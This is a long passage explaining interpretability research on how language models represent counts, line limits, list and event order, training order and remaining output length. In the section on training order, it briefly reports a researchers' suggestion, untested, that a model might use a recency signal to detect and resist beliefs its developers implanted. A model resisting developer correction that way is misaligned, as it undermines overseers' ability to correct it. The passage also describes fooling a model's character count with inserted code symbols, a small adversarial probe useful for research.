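Newline tokens carry a similar curve for the width of the line they end. Haiku detects an approaching limit by comparing this curve with the one for the current count, using what Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads.

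In the residual stream, the direction for a count of 50 is more similar to the direction for a width of 50 than to any other width, but the similarity is only about 0.25 on a scale where 1 means identical. A boundary head's query and key weights rotate the two curves so that they match almost perfectly, with a small offset. On an idealised circle, let count i lie at angle ωi and width k at angle ωk. If the head turns the count forward by an extra ωε, its match score is proportional to

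cos(ω(k − i − ε))

which peaks when k − i = ε, that is, when ε characters remain. A head with an offset of 8 would respond most strongly at 42 characters in a 50-character line and at 112 characters in a 120-character line. Rotary heads find the previous token by the same kind of turn, but there the designers built the rotation into the model, whereas Haiku learned this one. The rotation also works for separators other than single newlines, such as the vertical bars in a table.

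One boundary head is not enough to tell how many characters remain. In one layer, the first head's output is similar whether 5 or 17 characters remain, and it changes most when between 0 and 10 or between 15 and 20 are left. A second head's output changes most between 10 and 20, and a third's between 5 and 15. The sum of the three outputs traces a two-dimensional curve on which the numbers of remaining characters are evenly spaced. So near the limit, the code for characters remaining is closer to a per-step coordinate than is the count from which Haiku computes it, and it has to cover a much shorter range.

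The last step takes the length of the next word into account. About nine tenths of the way through the network, the number of characters remaining on the line and the length of the next token vary along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat plane can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it does not. On real text, a classifier based on this plane ranks a random place where a newline belongs above a random place where it does not 91% of the time. Some of its errors occur because Haiku predicts the wrong next word.

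Features in the late layers reflect the same comparison. One makes a newline more likely and "aluminum" less likely, but only if the word is too long for the space left. Others make a newline less likely when the word just fits. In the "aluminum" prompt, the margin is a single character, far less than the 5-character error of the early count. Haiku still gives the newline a probability of 79%.

### Why a curve works better than a line

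The simplest way to represent a count would be as distance along a single straight direction, but if 150 counts lay at equal intervals along a ray, the last vector would be 150 times as long as the first. Transformers rescale vectors to a standard length before each layer reads them, which would remove much of that difference.

A straight code also makes it hard to compare the count with the line width. An attention head's match score would be the count multiplied by the width, which does not peak at the limit. The score would be 2,450 after 49 characters of a 50-character line, but 2,480 after 31 characters of an 80-character line, where 49 characters remain.

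Giving every count its own dimension would avoid both problems but require 150 dimensions. It would also make 42 no more similar to 43 than to 142, so a slight miscount would be as damaging as a large one. A curve in six dimensions keeps nearby counts similar and distant counts distinct, and an attention head can rotate the curve to shift each count along it.

Because the counts are squeezed into so few dimensions, the similarity between two counts falls below zero as the distance between them grows, then rises again slightly before fading. Gurnee and colleagues reproduced these ripples in similarity in a simulation of 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, where each point attracts its six nearest neighbours on either side and repels all the others. The ripples cause little trouble in the model because the main peak is far larger than the others once match scores are converted into attention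 weights.

### Changing the count, and fooling it

To test whether Haiku uses the curve, the researchers removed the curve's dimensions from one early layer. Predictions became much worse where the next token was a newline and hardly changed elsewhere. As a control, the researchers removed the same number of random dimensions.

They then replaced the count at the end of the "aluminum" prompt, which was 42 characters. In three neighbouring early layers, they subtracted the average vector for 42 from the vector at that point and added the average vector for another count. They adjusted the vector for the preceding word to match. Changing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line. A similar replacement in the two dimensions for characters remaining also controlled the line break.

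The mechanism also pointed to a way to mislead the model. Some of the counting heads, which normally attend from one newline to the previous one, also attend to the string "@@". In listings of code changes, this string marks a point where a count might reasonably restart. Inserting it into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the line's length disrupted the newline prediction.

Of 180 two-character strings the researchers tried, most lowered the probability of a newline only moderately. The few that lowered it sharply were mostly code symbols such as "||" and ">>", and strings that drew more attention away from the newline tended to lower it more. The effect carried over to direct questions about which of two texts is shorter. Haiku's count is therefore a learned estimate that misleading cues can shift.

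### Where open models agree and differ

Anthropic does not publish Haiku's weights, so outsiders cannot repeat the study on the same model. In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) looked for the curve in open models instead. They wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters, measured how often each model predicted the newline where it belonged, and fitted probes at every layer.

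| Model | Newlines predicted correctly | Best layer for the probe | R² at that layer | Variation in three dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.9% | 11 | 0.87 | 93.9% |
| Pythia 410M | 63.8% | 6 | 0.72 | 97.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | 5 | 0.85 | 95.3% |
| Pythia 160M | 36.1% | 3 | 0.74 | 95.4% |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% (all sizes) | 6 | 0.36 | 78.8% |

Like Haiku, the stronger models have a smooth curve and features with hill-shaped ranges. But their counts are harder to read, the best layer is never among the first two, and three dimensions hold nearly all the variation, compared with six in Haiku. Size does not explain which models learn the task. The largest GPT-2 does far worse than the much smaller Pythia 410M, and Sinii and Balagansky suspect that differences in training data are the reason. The probe score also does not track behaviour closely. The two Pythia models have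 almost the same R², but the larger one predicts newlines correctly nearly twice as often.

The helix's apparent period may reflect the range of counts tested more than a fixed cycle inside the model. In Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, the helix completes one turn in about 155 characters, close to the 150-character width of the test texts. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) extended the range to 300 characters in Llama and found no second turn in the three dimensions they examined. The fit to an ideal helix fell from an R² of 0.69 to 0.18.

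Unlike Sinii and Balagansky, Todd and colleagues intervened in their models. Removing the three main dimensions of Llama's curve at layer 5 raised the model's average error at a width of 150 from 7.6 to 22.5 characters, while removing random dimensions had little or no effect. Removing three directions fitted to an ideal helix also had little effect at widths up to 150, so the directions that best match a helix are not necessarily the ones the model depends on.

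They then trained a small add-on to the model's early layers. The training rewarded it only for moving the internal count towards an ideal shape, not for correct newlines. Across widths up to 300, the average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3 with a helix, the most helpful of the shapes, and to 8.4 with an evenly spaced line. Ordinary training on the text lowered it to 4.6. Copying just the improved helix coordinates into the original model lowered the error only to 12.9, so most of the benefit came from other changes that the training had caused.

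The boundary heads have a close counterpart in a larger model. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked Llama 3.1 70B to write sentences with a given number of words and a given last word in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*. When asked for fewer than 11 words, the model nearly always wrote exactly the requested number. Errors grew slowly with length, and the median error at 24 words was under four words.

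Three heads in layer 18 respond over overlapping stretches of the sentence, one fairly early, one around the middle and one just before the end. Their queries track the current position and their keys track the target length, on two curves that line up much as they do in Haiku. This countdown covers a single sentence or string, not how much of a whole response remains.

The same heads work when the prompt gives no target length. Dunefsky and colleagues gave the model two random strings of equal length and then a third. When they copied in vectors from the closing marks of two shorter strings, the model predicted that the third string would end at roughly the shorter length. A probe built from the heads' output also responded near the ends of DNA sequences, table cells and tweets quoted in news articles.

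Other ordered quantities follow the pattern only in part. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026) examined bracket depth, code indentation, table position and the size of numbers in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3 4B. For brackets and table columns, one direction accounted for more than 90% of the variation between averages. The size of numbers needed four or five dimensions and showed no clear order.

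The bracket result is weaker than it looks, because in the smaller Gemma model the averages for depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical and only depth 0 stands well apart. The direction may therefore mainly separate "no open brackets" from "some". For indentation, heads in Qwen rearrange the averages far more than heads in Gemma do, but still keep them in order. Bassi and Tomar found that removing the main dimensions disables a probe, but they did not test whether it changes what the model writes.

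### How the curve forms in training

In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* (ICML 2026), Chaudhari followed a small transformer as it learned to break lines in synthetic text of one fixed width. The counting curve and accurate newlines emerged together, fairly abruptly. Before then, removing the dimensions that represent the count had no effect on the model's predictions. As the curve approached its final shape, removing them made predictions increasingly worse.

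During this transition, updates to the attention weights were concentrated in a few directions, and for a while the loss curved downwards along one direction. Chaudhari interprets this as an escape from a saddle point, where the loss is almost flat and training stalls until the weights move in a direction that lowers it. Starting from smaller random weights delayed the escape.

The counting curve formed as the model began to need it, unlike the position signal, which a probe can read even in an untrained transformer. However, a fixed width makes the problem easier than Haiku's, because the model can learn one limit instead of inferring the width from the text and comparing the count with it.

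Haiku's character count increases smoothly through every possible limit and becomes less precise as it grows. The sharp change comes later in the network, where the model compares the number of characters remaining with the length of the next word. A smooth internal scale therefore does not rule out a sharp boundary in behaviour, since a later step can produce one when the text reveals the limit and training rewards the model for respecting it.

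## How a model tracks which item or event came first

Knowing which of two events came first takes less information than knowing the position of each. Someone who has finished a detective novel may be sure that the will turned up before the funeral without knowing which page either event is on.

A blurred code for position can still show which of two items came first if they are far enough apart, just as Haiku's blurred character count separates distant counts much better than neighbouring ones. A model could also represent order without distance, by marking items as first, second and third regardless of how many words are between them.

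### Tags for listed items

To answer "What does Bob have?" after reading "Ann has the pear, Bob the fig", a model has to keep Bob together with the fig. Researchers call this binding. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied it with short texts that place, say, Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They found that LLaMA models add a tag to the vector of each name and each country. The vector for country a in pair k is roughly

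h = f(a) + b(k)

where f(a) stands for the country and b(k) for the tag. Names have tags of their own that match those of their countries. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose tag matches Bob's.

If the model uses these tags to match names to countries, swapping the countries' tags should swap the answers. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the first and second tags from 500 samples, added it to the first country's vector and subtracted it from the second's. The share of originally correct answers fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. Swapping the tags of both names and countries restored it to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

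The tag is separate from token position. When the researchers swapped the two names' positions by altering the rotary angles, the answers hardly changed. The model could distinguish tags reliably only when they were far enough apart. With two very similar tags, it picked the right country about half the time, about what guessing would give.

*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) found that such tags depend on order. The researchers gave Llama 2 7B lists of seven objects in seven boxes, then asked what one box contained. In the middle layers, the vectors for the box letters in the questions line up along one direction in the order of the list. Dai and colleagues moved the vector for the first box, Box Z, along this direction in equal steps.

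| Steps | Object at that place in the list | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | coffee | coffee |
| 1 | stone | stone |
| 2 | map | map |
| 3 | coat | map |
| 4 | string | string |
| 5 | watch | watch |
| 6 | meat | meat |

The third step did not reach "coat" because each place in the list covers a range along the direction, not a single point. A step of fixed size can therefore stay within one range or skip the next one.

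Boxes later in a list also have later token positions, so Dai and colleagues had to separate list order from token position. They used repeated dummy sentences to put boxes from different places in the list at the same token position, and the boxes still lined up in order. Adding filler words at the start of the text shifted every token but barely changed where the boxes fell along the direction. The order was also readable when the text mentioned boxes and objects without putting one inside the other. The direction therefore mainly encodes order, which the model uses for binding. The study covers only artificial lists and does not explain how the model builds this representation of order as it processes them.

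Later work suggests that the model tracks the order of the stated facts rather than the order of the entities mentioned. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) reports that the question's vector encodes this order and that the code carries over to new texts. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) reports that binding directions keep their overall structure when the text is shuffled, and that steering along them still changes the model's answers.

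### Long lists blur in the middle

Early binding experiments mostly used short lists. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on lists of up to 20 groups of items. It used pairs of texts designed so that different cues lead to different answers.

In the first text of one pair, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the second, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers copy the last token's vector from the second run into the first, at the last layer before the model looks up the answer. The model's new answer shows which information the vector carried.

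| Information in the copied vector | What it picks out in the first text | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the list: second | The second person's item | jam |
| Name in the question: Ann | Ann's item | ale |
| Pointer to the answer: pie | The word "pie" | pie |
| None of these | Tim's item, as before | tea |

With 20 groups, position in the list almost entirely determines the answer when it points to the start or end. When it points to the middle, it accounts for only about 20% of Gemma 2 2B's answers. Many of the other answers are items near the indicated position, so the model still encodes middle positions, but imprecisely. Probes also separate the first and last groups easily but confuse those in the middle, especially in longer lists.

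Models also use names and pointers to retrieve items, and the causal mask determines which of the two they can use. In "Tim loves tea", the vector for "tea" can contain information about Tim, but the vector for "Tim" cannot contain information about tea, which comes later. The model can therefore answer "What does Tim love?" by searching for an item marked with Tim's name. It cannot answer "Who loves tea?" by searching for a name marked with tea, so it stores a pointer to "Tim" in the vector for "tea" and later follows that pointer back.

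A vector that points to the answer is hard to distinguish from one that contains it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore used a second text whose answer, "cod", did not appear in the first. Copying the vector from the second text into the model's processing of the first did not make the model answer "cod", since the first text had no "cod" for the pointer to refer to. The model did answer "cod" when they copied the vector one layer later, after the lookup.

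They then wrote the score of each item i as a sum of the three cues:

score(i) = w_pos · N(i; p, σ(p)²) + w_lex · [i = l] + w_ref · [i = r]

Here p, l and r are the places that the position, name and pointer cues pick out, and the w's are weights. N is a bell curve centred on p, with a width σ(p) that is largest for places in the middle. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, so the name and pointer cues each add weight to a single place.

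The formula's predictions scored 0.95 for similarity to the model's answers, where 1 means identical. A rule that always picks the item at exactly place p scored 0.44, lower than the 0.50 for giving every item the same probability. Keeping all three cues but replacing the bell curve with the exact place lowered the formula's score to 0.85.

The blur depends mainly on the number of items. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded shorter lists with filler sentences to the length of a 20-group list, the results changed little. But with 10,000 tokens of filler, information about place almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group.

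This code is graded. The codes for absolute position and character count lose precision with distance from the start, but the list code becomes sharp again at the end. This may be because the model has processed the whole list before it reaches the question, so it could locate items from either end.

### Remembering order across a novel

*Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models* (Pink, Vo and colleagues, 2026) tests order memory with a novel, Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, whose passages are not implicitly numbered like the items in a list. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B and 70B the whole book, followed by two 50-word passages from it, and asked which passage had appeared first. For comparison, 97 people who had finished the book within the previous 30 days answered the same kind of question from memory.

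People and models both did better when the passages were further apart. Both were near chance for close passages, and the models reached at least 70% for distant ones. The smaller model's results did not differ significantly from people's at any distance. The larger model outperformed people on passages 16,000 to 24,000 words apart.

To test whether the models had worked out the order from the plot or already knew the book from training, Pink and colleagues cut the novel into blocks of four sentences and shuffled them. The models judged the order of passages in the shuffled text about as accurately as in the original, so they did not depend mainly on the plot.

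To find the source of the order information, the researchers compared the value vectors each attention head computed when the model first read a passage with the vectors the head retrieved from earlier text when the passage reappeared in the question. For each head, they found the direction along which its vectors varied most in a document of 60,000 random nouns. They then checked whether this direction also put passages in the right order in the shuffled novels and a transcript of the British House of Commons.

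Many heads contained order information when the models first read the passages. At retrieval, one head stood out in each model, L8H11 in the 8B model and L14H21 in the 70B model. When a passage reappears, L8H11 directs on average 64% of its attention to the original occurrence, and L14H21 directs 39%. The values these heads retrieve contain a rough record of when the passage occurred, and the same direction orders the passages both at first reading and at retrieval.

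Pink and colleagues removed this direction from the head's output, but only at the tokens of the two quoted passages, leaving the first reading intact. Accuracy fell by 10 to 15% in both models, to near chance on average. In the 8B model, doing the same to any other head did not significantly reduce accuracy. Strengthening the direction by a factor of 1.75 raised the 8B model's accuracy by up to 9%.

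The code does not depend on rotary encoding. The 8B model's vectors contained even more order information with the rotations switched off and random tokens as input. A randomly initialised copy contained little, so training probably creates the code. A probe can read position from an untrained transformer because of its architecture, but that effect alone is unlikely to explain this code.

Two smaller tests suggest how far the result extends. In the first, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B each had one such head. On texts of 8,000 tokens, removing its contribution lowered accuracy from 60% to 50% in Mistral and from 65% to 60% in Qwen. In the second, Llama 3.1 8B had to put four passages in order, where a score of 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Removing L8H11 lowered the score from 0.31 to 0.11 for a text of 25,000 words, but only from 0.63 to 0.54 for a text of 500 words. The model apparently has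 other ways to recover order over short stretches.

### Which occurrence wins

When a word has appeared several times, a model may continue from one occurrence rather than another. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, measured this preference in four transformers and three state-space or other recurrent models, which carry a running summary of the text forward. Each prompt repeated one token, the anchor, with random tokens in between, and ended with the anchor. The researchers averaged results over 5,000 prompts with fresh random tokens, so that no particular word had an advantage.

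All seven models gave extra probability to the tokens that had directly followed the anchor, a pattern called serial recall. The weight of each occurrence varied by model. Mistral gave more weight to late occurrences and Falcon-Mamba to early ones, while Gemma's weighting shifted from the middle towards the end as the number of repetitions grew.

A second experiment used five three-token episodes, each containing a unique cue, the shared anchor and a unique target. The prompt ended with one of the cues and the anchor, and the model had to predict the matching target. Most of the transformers usually ranked the correct target first, while Mamba and Falcon-Mamba were less reliable, especially for late episodes. Bajaj and colleagues write in their summary that retrieval was weakest in the middle of the prompt, but in their detailed results they report that Llama, Mistral and Qwen generally did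 best near the end. The evidence for a weak middle is less clear in this experiment than in the long lists.

Induction heads, which also help GPT-2 copy phrases, contribute to serial recall. Switching off the heads with the highest induction scores reduced serial recall more than switching off random heads in 13 of 16 comparisons, although the median difference in probability was only 0.000035. However, attention that favours nearby tokens would produce a preference for late occurrences even without a code for order.

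### The order of events and the order of telling

The codes for lists and passages follow the order of the text, so a model that relied on them would get the order wrong for events told in reverse, such as the museum's opening and the repair of its roof. Text order is a poor guide to event order in general. In the news articles examined in *Are Large Language Models Temporally Grounded?* (2023), only 1,866 of 3,333 pairs of events (56%) appear in the order they happened.

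Models tend to favour text that presents events in the order they happened. *Pragmatic competence of pre-trained language models through the lens of discourse connectives* (2021) had models choose between "before" and "after". At the start of a sentence, they strongly preferred "after", which puts the earlier event first. In the middle of a sentence, "before" puts the earlier event first, but the models were nearly evenly split between the two words. *Are Large Language Models Temporally Grounded?* also found a mild preference for chronological order, which largely disappeared when the text contained "before" or "after".

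Newer models still have trouble with reversed stories. *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the following accuracy on pairs of events where one happened before the other.

| Model | Told in order | Told in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 54.3% | 41.5% |
| Gemini | 45.0% | 21.4% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 43.6% | 28.2% |
| Qwen | 25.7% | 17.5% |

When a pair of events was told in reverse order, about three quarters of the wrong answers from every model except Qwen followed the order in the story. But the models also received the events as a list, and the order of that list may explain part of the drop in accuracy. Gemini's accuracy fell whenever the list contradicted the true order of events, regardless of the order in which the story told them. A regression found no significant effect of reversed telling, but it could not have detected one, because adjusting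 for the correct answer also removed the cue from the list.

These results describe models' answers and don't show how models represent order internally. The closest internal evidence comes from *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), which examines features related to the sequence of events in stories. Removing these features affects that aspect of storytelling somewhat more than others, but this does not establish whether they track the order in which events happen or the order in which the story tells them.

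No probing study seems to have cleanly separated the order in which events are told from the order in which they happen yet. One way to do this would be to train a probe on stories told in chronological order and test it on flashbacks. The probe would get the flashbacks right if it had learned the order of events, and consistently wrong if it had learned the order of telling.

### The order in which a model learned things

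A model's vectors also retain traces of the order in which it was trained. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B in six stages, each on questions and answers about a different set of famous people. They replaced the names with random strings or phrases such as "prickly cyan mouse" so that the model's prior knowledge could not reveal the stage.

They then asked the final model about these aliases and averaged its vectors for each stage. The six averages were in training order along one direction. On aliases it had not seen, a linear probe distinguished the first stage from the last with over 90% accuracy for random strings and about 80% for phrases. Neighbouring stages were harder to separate, particularly early ones, so this code is also graded and is most precise for recent material.

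The direction mostly tracks when the model last saw something, rather than when it first saw it. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues repeated one of the earlier stages at the end, that stage's average moved to the "most recent" end of the line. Material the model had never seen lay at the opposite end. Training on a stage's data for 15 passes instead of the usual five also moved its average further.

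But recency can't be the whole explanation. The researchers trained the model for another 30 passes on all six sets mixed together, which made every set equally recent. The probe still distinguished the first set from the last about 63% of the time for random strings and 60% for phrases.

Several controls rule out simpler explanations. Probes performed at chance when the researchers mixed the sets from the start, used a model without the extra training or shuffled the labels. To test whether the probes were just detecting greater model confidence about recent material, the researchers matched early and late examples on six statistics of the vectors, such as their length, and separately on seven statistics of the output, such as its uncertainty. At most token positions, matching reduced the probes' accuracy barely more than discarding the same amount of data at random.

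The signal is much weaker for individual training examples. In another experiment, every person appeared in both training stages, but with different questions in each. Probes identified which stage had contained a particular question with only about 60% accuracy, and further training on mixed data erased this signal.

After additional training, the model could report which of two stages an unfamiliar alias came from with 79.8% accuracy. This shows that the model can use the information, but not that it normally does. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that a model might use this information to detect and resist beliefs that developers had recently implanted, but they did not test this. They experimented on models of up to 8 billion parameters, using artificial data added after the original training. It is still unknown whether a model keeps a similar record of its original training.

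## How far ahead a model represents its own output

When a model writing the sentence about the museum reaches "builders", its vectors may already contain information about the next words, "will repair its roof". Haiku similarly represents how many characters remain on a line, but it can infer the limit from the earlier lines. A model writing an answer usually has no such limit to guide it.

A model could represent the text it has not yet written in different ways. It could keep a count of the remaining tokens that falls by exactly one with each new token, whatever the text is about. It could keep a rough estimate of the remaining length, which could rise if an answer turned out to need more work. It could also represent a particular upcoming word, such as "roof", without representing how many tokens away it is.

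### The next few tokens

*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) measured how much a single vector in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, reveals about the tokens after the next one. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", GPT-J continues with "New York City". The model predicts the next token from the vector for "in", so that vector has to favour "New", but it need not contain anything about "York" or "City".

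The researchers trained linear probes to predict these later tokens. They also replaced the last token's vector in an unrelated prompt with the vector and let GPT-J continue. The most successful version used a prompt of ten artificial tokens tuned to draw out the information. At the best layer, it predicted later tokens with more than 48% accuracy. A baseline built from counts of token pairs scored 20.1% on the second token ahead.

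GPT-J's own layers helped produce the transplant's predictions. When the current token was an ordinary lowercase word, the transplant gave the right second token 51.9% of the time, compared with 26.4% and 20.8% for two kinds of linear probe.

For names that span several tokens, accuracy was 44% for the second token ahead, 42% for the third and 37% for the fourth, the furthest that Pal and colleagues tested. The method understates the decline because it supplies the tokens in between. To predict "City", for example, GPT-J received "New York" as well as the transplanted vector. The test also included only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which tend to be easier. Accuracy on the second token ranged from 26% where the model had little confidence in its next token to 95% where it was almost certain.

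*Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports a stricter test on ordinary text, in which linear probes predicted later tokens from a single vector. A prediction counted as correct if the true token was among the probe's top five. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and by the eighth token ahead the probes were no longer clearly better than a baseline that uses only token frequencies. This held at every layer of all three models tested.

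### Preparation or by-product

A vector can reveal later tokens even if the model did nothing to prepare for them, because whatever helps predict the next token can also help predict later ones. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) call this explanation "breadcrumbs". The alternative is "pre-caching", in which the model computes something at one token only because it may be useful at a later one.

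Training can reward pre-caching because later tokens read the vectors of earlier ones. Let ℓ_j be the loss at position j and θ_i the weights as the model uses them at position i. The training signal for θ_i is

∂ℓ_i/∂θ_i + Σ_(j>i) ∂ℓ_j/∂θ_i

The first term improves the prediction at position i. The sum improves later predictions by changing the information position i makes available to them. Wu and colleagues trained a model without the sum, which they call myopic training, and compared it with a model trained in the ordinary way. The gap in loss between the two models measures how much pre-caching helps.

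The first experiment uses an artificial task in which it helps to prepare for later outputs. At each position, a two-layer transformer receives a random number x and a switch. The model has to return x if the switch is off, or the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers if it is on. Computing ten sines at once is hard for such a small network, so it helps to compute each sine when its number arrives and store it.

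The ordinary model learned to compute the sine of the current number in advance. Probes detected the sine in the model's vectors after the first layer, before any output required it. The model stored the sines even when the switch was on only 1% of the time, when any given sine had about a 90% chance of never being needed. In that setting, its loss was 0.096. The myopic model's loss was 1.10, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero.

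Natural text gave a different result. Wu and colleagues trained models with the smallest GPT-2 architecture on passages of 64 tokens. Ordinary training reached a loss of 3.28 and myopic training 3.40, while a version that could not read earlier tokens reached 5.33. Myopic training therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of reading earlier text. They also trained a model to optimize next-token prediction alone, while a frozen ordinary model supplied the vectors for earlier tokens. Its loss was only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's, so preparing for later tokens reduces the ordinary model's accuracy on the next token very little.

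In the same comparison on Pythia models of 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap widened with model size. The largest of these is small by current standards, and the passages were again only 64 tokens long, so the experiments do not settle how much current models prepare over a whole answer. They do show that transformers can learn to prepare for later tokens and that small ones rarely do so on ordinary text.

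### A rhyme chosen before its line

Preparation is easier to look for in rhyming verse than in ordinary text, because the poem's form fixes where the rhyme must go. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", and features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the first word of that line. The researchers had guessed that it wrote word by word without much forethought.

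Suppressing these features often made the line end in "habit" instead. The earlier words changed as well, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". Injecting features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems made the line end in that word in 70% of cases, even though it often did not rhyme.

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) looked for the same behaviour in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They collected first lines ending in ten rhyme families, such as "-ing" and "-ight". To steer a model from one family to another, they took the difference between the two families' average vectors, multiplied it by 1.5, and added it at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break.

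Steering the last word consistently changed the rhyme. In most models, steered second lines ended in the new rhyme family about as often as unsteered ones rhymed correctly. In one couplet, Gemma 2 9B wrote the second line "Soaring above where true joy will sing" without steering, and "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" when steered towards "-ight".

A changed rhyme does not by itself show that the model chose it in advance, because steering the last word of the first line might only change the sound that the model looks back to at the end of the second. The words in the middle of the second line are more important evidence. Maar and colleagues took second lines that the models had written without steering, removed the first line and the final word, and had the same model write a new ending. In every model, the new word belonged to the original rhyme family more often than expected by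 chance, so the middle of the line had already been leading towards the rhyme.

The same method worked on short answers. The researchers chose pairs of nouns that need different articles, such as "an eye" and "a heart", and steered the model at the end of the question. This changed both the noun in the answer and the words before it.

The small benefit of pre-caching in GPT-2 doesn't necessarily contradict these results, because Wu and colleagues averaged over every token of ordinary text, where few words depend on a choice made a line earlier. The sound of "grab it" is also useful information that the model may compute anyway, so some of the preparation for a rhyme could have started as breadcrumbs.

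At the line break, the model represents a word or a family of sounds. The poem's form places that word or sound at the end of the next line, so the model does not need to represent that "rabbit" is seven words away. Neither group tested whether it does.

### How much is left to write

Answers often run to hundreds of tokens, and probes cannot predict individual words that far ahead. *Emergent Response Planning in LLM* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) instead tested whether probes could use a prompt's vectors to predict general properties of the answer. These included its length, the number of reasoning steps, the animal that would appear in a story and whether a multiple-choice answer would be correct. The probes had one small hidden layer, and the researchers tested them on four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, each before and after training to follow instructions.

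In the instruction-trained models, the length a probe predicted correlated strongly with the actual length. The correlation was weaker in the base models and when the researchers tested a probe on a different dataset. These correlations do not show how many tokens a probe is off by. Probes for the other kinds of property did better than random guessing, which is easy when the wording of a prompt already makes some answers likelier.

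When Dong and colleagues prompted the models to estimate the length of their answers before generating them, the base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the real length. Most of the instruction-trained models did only slightly better, and still far worse than the probes.

*How Much is Left?* (Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues, 2026) measures the error in tokens, using linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B, Olmo 3 7B and Mistral 7B with seven sets of prompts. In two artificial sets, the model counts up or down between zero and a given number, which fixes the length of the answer. The other five contain maths problems, exam questions, long reasoning tasks and trivia.

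They compared a probe that reads the model's vectors at every token with two simpler predictors. One always gives the median remaining length for that dataset, which requires knowing only the type of task. The other takes a probe's estimate at the end of the prompt and subtracts one for each token written, without using the answer's content. The table shows the average errors for Llama.

| Dataset | Always the median | Countdown from the prompt | Probe at every token |
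|---|---|---|---|
| Counting up | 117.8 | 29.8 | 34.4 |
| Counting down | 117.8 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 70.2 | 44.0 | 36.6 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 151.2 | 123.3 | 109.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 172.5 | 123.3 | 123.6 |
| OpenThoughts (long reasoning) | 187.8 | 129.1 | 131.5 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 61.1 | 60.9 | 50.1 |

Across the three models, the probe beat the median in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. It beat the countdown by more than one token in 13, tied with it in two and did worse in five. Vectors in the middle of an answer therefore often improve on the first estimate, but much of the information is already there when the prompt ends.

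Some of that early information comes from the wording of the prompt. On Llama's school maths answers, always guessing the median total length gave an error of 58.7 tokens. A simple formula based on the prompt's length and vocabulary reduced this to 50.5, and the probe reduced it to 42.3, so the formula achieved half of the probe's improvement. The probe could not have done much better, because the same prompt produces answers of different lengths. When Merzouk and colleagues generated ten answers to each prompt, a typical answer was about 30 to 35 tokens longer or shorter than the median for that prompt.

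This probe does not work on all text, as a step counter should. Probes trained on one of the five natural datasets beat the median on a different dataset in 29 of 44 tests. Probes trained on the counting tasks did so in only 2 of 28 tests, neither of them on natural text. A probe trained on counting up had an error of 228.9 tokens on Llama's exam answers, compared with 172.5 for the median. On the counting tasks, the probe may have learned to read the number in the prompt instead of a general signal for length.

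The estimate also rises when an answer changes course. In Qwen3 4B's maths answers, it rose by 73 tokens on average at the word "Wait", which often introduces a correction, but fell by 0.7 at comparable points elsewhere. The comparison did not control for the word itself, so the probe may simply have learned that much text tends to follow "Wait".

In one extreme case, which the researchers picked from the answers with the largest errors, the model had just written "25" in the phrase "25 years old". The probe predicted that about 6 tokens remained, but there were 807. Five tokens later, at "Wait", the estimate rose from 71 to 277. The first estimate seems to have been so low because the sentence looked like a final answer. This fits an estimate based on content much better than a counter.

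Merzouk and colleagues averaged the error over all positions, so it is not clear whether the estimate of remaining length becomes more accurate near the end of the output. The estimate had a lower average error than a countdown from a length predicted at the prompt. Because such a countdown mostly keeps its initial error, this shows that the estimate improves at some point during generation, but not at which point. In Llama 3.1 70B, some attention heads respond just before the end of a sentence or string, so a more precise signal may exist over short distances.

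The results cover only answers that ended within 1,024 tokens. This limit excluded 31% of Llama's test answers on the long reasoning tasks, so the study does not show whether a model has any estimate for answers that run much longer.

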